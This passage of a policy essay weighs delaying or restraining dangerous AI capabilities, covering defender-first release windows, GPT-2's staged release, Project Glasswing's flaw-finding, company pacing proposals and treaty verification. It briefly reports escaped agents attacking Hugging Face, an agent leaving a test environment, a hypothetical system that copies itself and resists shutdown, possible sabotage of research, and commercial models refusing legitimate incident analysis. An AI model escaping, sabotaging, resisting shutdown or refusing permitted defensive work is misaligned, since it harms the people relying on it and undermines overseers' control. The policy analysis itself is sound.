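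Toner argues that because copying a capability keeps getting cheaper, a rule about a fixed level of capability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack the power grid, has to cover more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by guarding enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Toner therefore expects that trying to keep misusable AI from terrorists indefinitely would fail and would require intrusive surveillance.

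Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping a new model private for longer, or testers can lengthen it by recognising the danger earlier, for instance by measuring how much a model helps novices with laboratory work. If testers recognise the danger three months sooner, the water companies gain as much time as they would from a three-month delay in release, without making customers wait.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe what people could do with the time. Restrictions on AI affect which capabilities exist and who gets them. Adaptation reduces the harm from capabilities that people already have. In one of the paper's examples, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to secret files. The company and the government can adapt in three ways:

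- Avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier. The company can hide its employees' contact details, and the government can make punishment more likely.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff to spot such emails and let very few of them open the most sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage from a successful attempt. The company can keep some false documents on its servers, so that a thief can't tell which ones to trust.

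Bernardi and colleagues point out that adaptation usually takes deliberate effort. Fewer pedestrians die on British roads than in the past, partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. They also argue that adaptation lets people keep the benefits of a capability. Removing knowledge of viruses from a model might hinder a bioterrorist, but it would also hinder students and scientists fighting disease.

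Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short if power and water companies find it very hard to change their security practices, or if several new threats arrive together. Keeping newer models private also would not help if someone discovered a technique that suddenly made models already released much better at hacking. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of that problem.

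### Who does a delay hold up?

Withholding a model delays only the people who can't get something similar. In Commey's baseline example, sophisticated attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute, and ordinary defenders take 1.43. If a developer withheld the model from both groups, the defenders would on average go without one for about four and a half months longer than the attackers.

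A developer can try to prevent this by giving selected defenders the model first, in what Commey calls a defender-first window. The head start works only if they put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the rate at which selected defenders finish, λ the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and τ the length of the window in years. The chance that a typical defender finishes in time is

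P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction is the chance that the defender finishes before the attacker if the window never closes. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes. With μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, a one-year window gives 0.725 × 0.968, or about 70%. The table compares this with a case of slow defenders and fast attackers.

| Average time needed | Three-month window | One-year window | Window that never closes |
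|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders 5 months, attackers 13 months (μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95) | 42% | 70% | 72% |
| Defenders 2 years, attackers 3 months (μ = 0.5, λ = 4) | 8% | 11% | 11% |

Keeping the model private for more than a year would barely help in the second case, because by then there is a 99% chance that one side has already finished. The attacker finishes first eight times out of nine. If the defenders could finish in an average of three months, as the attackers do, their chance of success in a one-year window would rise from 11% to 50%. Paying for more engineers to repair software could therefore do more good than extending the delay.

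The formula assumes that each side has a constant chance of finishing at any moment and that neither affects the other. In practice, a rival company could publish its weights and give thousands of attackers a substitute on the same day. The formula also leaves out leaks from the selected defenders. As a rough guide, open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If attackers took about six months to get a substitute (λ = 2), the fast defenders would have a 55% chance in a one-year window. Commey warns, however, that the gap between release dates isn't the same as the time a particular attacker needs.

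Commey also compares four release policies by adding up their benefits, the attacks they allow and the lasting losses from released weights that nobody can withdraw. The comparison uses 2,048 combinations of assumptions, including how fast attackers find substitutes and how much casual misuse a release encourages.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best | Conditions that favour it |
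|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | Moderate casual misuse, attackers who find substitutes quickly |
| Defender-first window, then open weights with safeguards | 31.3% | More casual misuse, large benefits from giving defenders wide access |
| Permanently controlled access | 18.3% | Severe casual misuse, attackers who find substitutes slowly |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | Very little casual misuse |

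Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data, so these shares aren't the probabilities that each policy is right. The shares also depend heavily on the ranges chosen. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones, where it is almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. Many results are also close. The defender-first window is best in 642 combinations, but its margin is negligible in 118 of them.

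The comparison is more useful for showing which facts matter. As casual misuse goes from the lowest quarter of its range to the highest, the share of combinations in which controlled access is best rises from 2.5% to 38.2%. As the benefits of wider access increase, that share falls from 31.5% to 6.5%. So withholding a model may be worthwhile if it stops enough amateurs, even if sophisticated attackers can easily find a substitute.

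### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it first published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It released two larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, 264 days after the announcement by Commey's count.

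The capability stopped being exclusive to OpenAI before the delay ended. Two recent graduates of Brown University published their own model of the same size in August, roughly six months after the announcement and more than two months before OpenAI released the original. They trained it with about $50,000 of cloud computing. They didn't have the withheld weights, but OpenAI had described the method.

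OpenAI used the time mainly to learn about possible harms. Researchers at Cornell University found that readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version. That small difference suggested that publishing the full model would add little risk. Other researchers studied whether extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, though it said this was not accurate enough to use alone. By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

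This is weak evidence that the delay prevented harm. GPT-2 often became incoherent after a few paragraphs, so propagandists may have had little use for it. But releasing the model in stages did let OpenAI change its plans if the smaller versions caused trouble. It also caused little inconvenience, because few people depended on a model that wrote unreliable prose.

### Project Glasswing

In 2026 Anthropic gave defenders a head start with a much more dangerous capability. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing (Anthropic, 2026), which let partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation use an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and repair flaws in important software. About 50 organisations had access at first. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse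 of such a model. The delay was therefore meant to allow time to repair software and to develop better safeguards.

The partners identified more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first few weeks, and by July they had verified at least 129,000 of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic considers the second figure an undercount because only some partners answered its survey. That figure counts flaws found, not flaws repaired, so it doesn't show how much safer the partners' software became. Some individual results are clearer because they count repairs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and the security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many repairs as usual in a release.

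Anthropic also searched for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and reported them to its maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which was as follows on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
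| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be repaired | 629 |

Almost seven months after the project began, maintainers had repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Some of the reports were recent, and Anthropic doesn't learn of every repair. It also sent 3,225 reports without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. But the main difficulty is a shortage of people. Each reviewer has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report, and then a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to design a repair. By May, several maintainers had said they were overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Once a repair is released, it protects only the users who install it.

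Companies repairing their own code were much faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that scans code and suggests repairs, fixed more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale. The comparison suggests that a head start is most useful to organisations that control their own software and have staff to fix it, and that some repairs didn't depend on exclusive access to Mythos Preview.

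Critics think that Anthropic has exaggerated the project's value. In June the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release details. The security company VulnCheck, which has followed the project since April, reports in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic's detailed list marked only 217 flaws as fixed in November, 15 more than in September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, also gives the figure of 217. Anthropic's own total is 629, which may be higher because it includes fixes whose details are still secret, but both numbers are small compared with the number of flaws found.

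VulnCheck also reports that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that it attributes to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may be of little use to attackers, or defenders may have repaired the useful ones in time. The count excludes flaws that remain secret, which attackers may not have found yet. A more worrying VulnCheck figure is the number of duplicates on Anthropic's list, which rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. Some of the increase may be delayed bookkeeping, but if other researchers are finding the same flaws while the reports wait, attackers could find them too.

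The head start was probably months long. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that many rivals would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which partly matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability, on 27 July, 111 days after Glasswing began. More than three months later, most of the reported open-source flaws were still not fixed.

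Anthropic did develop stronger safeguards during the delay. On 9 June, nine weeks after Glasswing began, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with most cybersecurity work blocked, but the government forced it to suspend the model three days later. Anthropic has since widened access to the blocked abilities in steps. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes an arrangement in which Mythos 5 scans a company's code and returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. The customer can't prompt the model directly, which makes asking for an attack harder.

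In October Anthropic added three levels of access for vetted security teams. The Hacker News reports that in a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cybersecurity tasks, the safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for teams with the lowest level of access. They blocked none for teams authorised to simulate attacks, and the model completed 34, as many as it did with no safeguards. Glasswing, which began as a temporary head start, has therefore become something closer to permanently controlled access.

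### The restricted cryptography findings

AI companies have also held back discoveries made with their models. OpenAI and Anthropic told the American government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. The National Security Agency then asked them to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

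In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December 2026, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Outsiders can't easily judge that claim while the findings are secret.

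Secrecy could help here because replacing a cryptographic method takes a long time. Researchers showed in 2005 that SHA-1, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file, was weaker than intended. Many systems still used it in 2017, when another team produced the first practical forgery. If a new weakness affects methods built into bank cards, phones and satellites, engineers may need years to replace those methods.

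But a discovery is harder to contain than a hosted model. Someone who learns the central idea may be able to use it without the AI that found it, and another laboratory may find it independently. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

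Goldwasser's distinction between disclosure and research affects what a delay would achieve. If the companies kept an attack secret for six months while engineers replaced the weak method, defenders would gain time. If they stopped the research for that long, they might also delay finding other weak methods and designing better ones, while foreign researchers continued. In Commey's formula, such a pause could lower the defenders' rate without changing the attackers' rate. Secrecy is also more limited here than for most software flaws, because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them after they discover the weakness. Replacing the method later protects only new messages.

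### What waiting costs

Every month of delay also postpones the capability's benefits, so the best window is usually shorter than the longest possible one. Suppose that protecting a system before attackers have a substitute is worth $20 million and that each month of delay costs $1 million in lost benefits. With the faster defenders from the earlier example, the expected gains are:

- three months: 42% of $20 million, minus $3 million, or $5.4 million
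- five months: 55% of $20 million, minus $5 million, or $6 million
- twelve months: 70% of $20 million, minus $12 million, or $2 million

Holding the capability back for about five months is best. If defenders are slower and attackers are faster, even a one-month delay isn't worth it, because it costs $1 million and gains only about $0.7 million.

A delay can also hurt the defenders it leaves out. Glasswing included about 200 organisations after its expansion in June, but Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The safeguards on public models also hinder legitimate work. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work.

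Hugging Face had this problem in July 2026 while investigating the attack by OpenAI's escaped agents. Its staff needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff used GLM-5.2 on their own computers. Commey suggests that hospitals, power companies and other important organisations should arrange a fallback like this in advance, or agree with a provider on an emergency service for identified staff.

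Whoever chooses the recipients also gains power. Glasswing's first partners included several of the world's richest technology companies, among them Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Choosing them makes sense for security because billions of people use their software, but early access to a strong general-purpose model could also help them against smaller competitors. Anthropic is expanding the project with the American government, so a foreign hospital's access may depend partly on officials in Washington. Providing only the repairs, as Claude Security does, spreads some of the benefit without giving each customer the model.

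Developers also have a commercial interest in these choices. Commey notes that controlled access protects a company's subscription income and gives it data about its users, whether or not the restriction improves security. A company could therefore keep a model restricted for too long and describe this as caution. A company that wants its model to become an industry standard may instead publish it too soon, because others would suffer most of the harm.

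Commey recommends tying the end of a window to finished work, such as tested repairs and the number of open-source projects covered, and reviewing the decision whenever a foreign substitute appears. A fixed deadline is easier for outsiders to check, but it can pass with most of the repairs undone. The US government has started to build part of such a system. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that receives reports of flaws found with AI, checks them and passes the most urgent ones to the organisations that need to act. Gold Eagle had already begun accepting and ranking reports, but the announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone repaired the flaws.

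## Could companies or governments agree to hold a capability back everywhere?

A developer that withholds a model alone delays the capability only until a rival offers something similar, which for hacking skills has recently taken months. If all developers agreed to wait, the delay could last as long as they all kept to the agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for such arrangements in 2026, but mostly for models that don't exist yet. None of them called for withdrawing a model the public already uses.

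### What the companies proposed

On 28 July, the employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (the frontier means the most capable models at any time). They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Fortune (2026) found its wording careful and slightly vague, which probably made it easier to sign. The employees did not say how much to slow down, who would decide, or what would happen to anyone who refused.

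Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September. He argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, joint governance of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China. Later that month President Trump and the heads of major AI companies signed an accord on internal monitoring, outside reviews and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

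On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the plan, describes its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using one internally.
- Government testers or licensed outsiders could block a model's release or its training.
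- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees, as bank supervisors do.
- Companies would wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better and better successors without human guidance. Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day wait, during which its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. It also postponed initial training of its next model from November to at least January and delayed full internal deployment of another. It paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei calls these steps experiments,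 not permanent commitments.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) presents the gap between 14 days and 60 days as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. Investors didn't seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, but their reaction to a two-week wait shows little about whether they would accept a longer one.

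OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew.

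To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, an idea that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of n words, it is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

where each p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. (Real models predict word fragments, but the calculation is the same.) If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity would be 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model might give them 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, for a perplexity of about 2.5. Under an agreement, companies might promise not to go below a certain perplexity until they had shown that people could still monitor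 what such a model does.

| Proposal | What it would restrain | Effect on existing models |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nothing yet | None |
| Amodei's risk assessments and outside tests | Training, internal use and release of new frontier models | Could keep a finished model from release |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new model to build its successor | Delays one internal use of a finished model |
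| Amodei's capability levels | Training or deployment without matching safeguards | Could hold up finished models that lack them |
| Anthropic's pause in releases | General release of new frontier models | Keeps finished models from the public, but leaves those on sale |
| OpenAI's limits | Models beyond an agreed level | None, if the level is above the best current model |

The plans therefore affect existing capabilities mainly inside the companies that have them. If a company had just trained a much better flaw finder, testers could stop the company from selling it, and the waiting period could stop the company from using it to improve its next model. Customers would keep the flaw finder they already had.

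### Would the companies' plans work?

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, argue that the waiting period is too weak because researchers would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the new model would make research 20% faster, the work a company does during a 60-day wait would have taken 50 days with the new model, so the company loses only 10 days. Using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait after each new model would postpone superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two.

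These estimates depend on one forecast of a process nobody has observed. They also measure only how much later superintelligence would arrive. A wait could be useful even if it hardly changed that date, because testers might catch a model sabotaging research before the company lets it work on its successor.

David Sacks, the Trump adviser, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that powerful companies would use regulation for their own benefit, usually against competitors. Some features of the plan don't fit this charge, such as its exemption for companies far behind the frontier. Amodei also wants to keep states free to pass stricter laws and companies liable for harm they carelessly cause, and Mowshowitz supports both in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). But a company about to catch up would face the new tests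 just as it became a threat to the leaders, which include Anthropic.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But he asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. This is a good reason for legislators to choose the limits and the testers themselves, but a less convincing reason to have no limits.

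OpenAI's plan is the hardest to assess because so much of it is missing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. There are also doubts about the plan's measure, perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. Perplexity would be a poor guide to a particular skill such as finding software flaws, because better tools can improve the skill without changing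 the model's perplexity.

Any agreement between companies would be hard to enforce. Each company would be tempted to break it, especially if rivals couldn't see what it was doing internally. Evaluators with access to internal work would help. An agreement between competitors to withhold products might also need government approval to avoid breaking competition law.

Both companies have shown that they can pause on their own. In September OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models because an agent had got out of a test environment. The company says the interruption put it at a real disadvantage to competitors. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei considers even six weeks a substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also says they are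 rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. An American law could keep any American company from falling behind the others by slowing them all, but a slowdown of more than a year would probably need China's agreement.

### A treaty that limits training

Peter Barnett considers what such an agreement would involve in *The Closing Window*, though he isn't calling for an immediate halt.

In Barnett's plan, states would ban training runs that used more than a set amount of computing power. They would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and check one another's compliance. Developers could still do small training runs, or larger ones for narrow and safe purposes. People could also keep running existing AI systems, because Barnett doesn't consider them catastrophically dangerous.

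The states would also have to restrict research into more efficient training. Barnett cites a yearly improvement in efficiency of between 3 and 60 times. At that rate, a developer could reach the same capability after two years with between a ninth and a 3,600th of the computing. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit on computing to match, and eventually it would cover small groups of chips, and perhaps a single consumer graphics card.

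Barnett's plan needs a clearer distinction between safe and dangerous models than he gives. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help develop another model that could, or do either after modification. Anthropic estimates that Claude already led about a quarter of the company's research and development in August 2026. If that counts as substantial help, governments might have to control the running of some existing models from the first day of a treaty. Barnett acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to measure such a threshold.

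### Why a dangerous model is harder to contain than to prevent

Governments can find a large training run fairly easily because it takes thousands of chips. Once the model exists, it can run on a few chips, and nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Governments would therefore have to monitor much smaller groups of chips for as long as the danger lasted. Barnett thinks that this might be prohibitively difficult and that not training the model would cost far less.

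A model that could automate AI research would be especially hard to contain. Anyone running it might use it to find cheaper ways to train other dangerous models, which would also undermine the limit on training. Restrictions on human researchers, such as regular interviews about their work, would be less effective if AI could do the research.

The worst case would be a dangerous system that could obtain its own computing power, copy itself and resist being shut down. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet, but even those measures might not be enough to stop it.

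Barnett identifies 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, in four groups, and judges how reversible each one is.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | – | Losing track of existing chips, losing track of new production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| Limits on training | More efficient algorithms, new methods (including running models for longer) | Training spread across many sites, failed restrictions on research | – |
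| Dangerous models | Training one, releasing one, releasing one that operates by itself | – | – |
| Politics | – | Dependence on AI and public support for it, geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies, refusal of inspections, weak deterrence |

All five entries in the first column involve knowledge or software that people can copy. Governments can't undo the spread of a better training method, whereas one that refuses inspectors this year can admit them next year. Barnett therefore wants governments to act early, particularly because they may not notice when they have passed a point of no return. The ratings are judgements, and they don't cover how likely each of these things is or how soon it might happen.

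Growing dependence on AI is another reason to act early. People would give up less under restraint if existing systems could keep running, but many investors have bet on better systems. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint as their wealth and political influence grow.

### Checking what chips are running

To hold back a capability that today's models already have, governments would need inspectors to check how people run those models. The inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference, then either confirm that chips run only approved models or look for forbidden work, such as developing biological weapons.

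Inspectors could check which model a data centre uses by rerunning a random sample of past requests on an approved model and comparing the answers. If the data centre had handled 1% of its requests with a forbidden model, a sample of 500 would have a 99.3% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^500). This assumes that inspectors have complete records and can reliably tell the models' answers apart.

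Inspecting models wouldn't help much to hold back a capability that most of them share. Even one of Anthropic's smallest models could write the kind of attack code behind the Claude Fable 5 suspension, so approving only models without that ability might rule out nearly every useful one. Inspectors would instead have to check how people use the models, which would mean seeing more of customers' private work. Even then, a request to find a flaw can look the same whether the person wants to repair it or exploit it.

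The technology for monitoring chips isn't ready. Barnett describes early work on it but says it has to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations and withstand a government determined to cheat. Until then, states that distrusted the monitoring could demand to see everything each other's chips were doing. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it. That would also end the benefits of existing AI, which Barnett's plan is meant to preserve.

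*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that governments could verify a slowdown with human inspectors instead of waiting for new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could question employees and read staff messages, code and records of chip use, using AI to search the records for anything suspicious. They could also check how much computing power a company used to run its models internally, and how long it let AI agents work unsupervised. To look for secret projects, governments would compare chip makers' production and sales records with the chips each country had declared, then check satellite images and electricity use.

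Inspections could work reasonably well for internal deployment, because a few companies have the strongest models and already keep detailed records. But inspectors at those companies couldn't see what thousands of people were doing with downloaded models. Inspections therefore suit an agreement to delay the next generation of AI much better than one to stop flaw-finding everywhere.

Barnett, Choussat and Khoja all cite the nuclear treaties under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's military sites despite deep distrust. These treaties show that rivals can accept intrusive inspections but can also end them. Russia suspended its participation in the last of these treaties in 2023.

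### Would the United States and China want it?

The two countries could do a lot together because they lead AI development and because very few factories make advanced AI chips. Those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print circuits. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Barnett thinks tracking new chips is much easier than finding those already sold, so this advantage could shrink as more chips reach small buyers.

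Choussat and Khoja argue that the American and Chinese governments also have good reasons to agree. Terrorists with AI-designed weapons, mass unemployment or an AI system out of control could harm both countries, wherever the AI came from. If either country seemed close to military dominance, the other might resort to sabotage, and the conflict could escalate. Choussat and Khoja expect that political support could appear quickly after a serious shock. They think China would have a strong incentive to accept if the United States then slowed its own companies and offered mutual inspections.

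They also argue that inspections would expose fewer secrets than people fear, since spies and departing employees already reveal much of what AI companies know. But if China, which is behind, can already learn from American companies this way, it may have less reason to accept an agreement that lets American inspectors into its own. A freeze at the current level would also preserve the American lead. China might prefer a limit that lets it catch up, and the United States might refuse such a limit for the same reason.

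The value of AI gives both countries another reason to keep going. According to Karpf, Anthropic has told investors that its potential market is worth $30 trillion. OpenAI describes the most capable systems as increasingly vital to nations. Military uses are particularly hard to restrict by treaty because even governments that are complying may refuse to let a rival inspect their secret data centres. Barnett doubts that leaders would accept such inspections today. He also thinks a treaty would need credible penalties, possibly including military force in extreme cases, which leaders might be unwilling to threaten.

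Amodei wants to work with China on safety but keep restricting its access to advanced chips, so that authoritarian states don't build powerful AI first. Export controls may give American companies enough of a lead to slow down a little, but they also give China a reason to suspect that a joint slowdown is another way to hold it back. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help prevent a misunderstanding during a crisis, but it wouldn't limit what either country builds or runs.

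### The benefits that would be lost

Some opponents of joint restraint think it would be a mistake even if it were possible. Amodei calls a general pause undesirable as well as infeasible. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. For patients like his father, even a year's delay could be fatal. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Mowshowitz's doubts are justified, a slower path could save more lives than would be lost to the delay.

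The downsides of an agreement depend on what it restricts. Choussat and Khoja would let companies keep training narrow systems for medicine and other beneficial science, and Barnett would let people keep using existing models. Patients would then lose only the discoveries that needed a stronger general model. OpenAI worries that less competition could concentrate power. Limits that every leading company had to follow would reduce that risk, but they wouldn't help a newcomer catch up.
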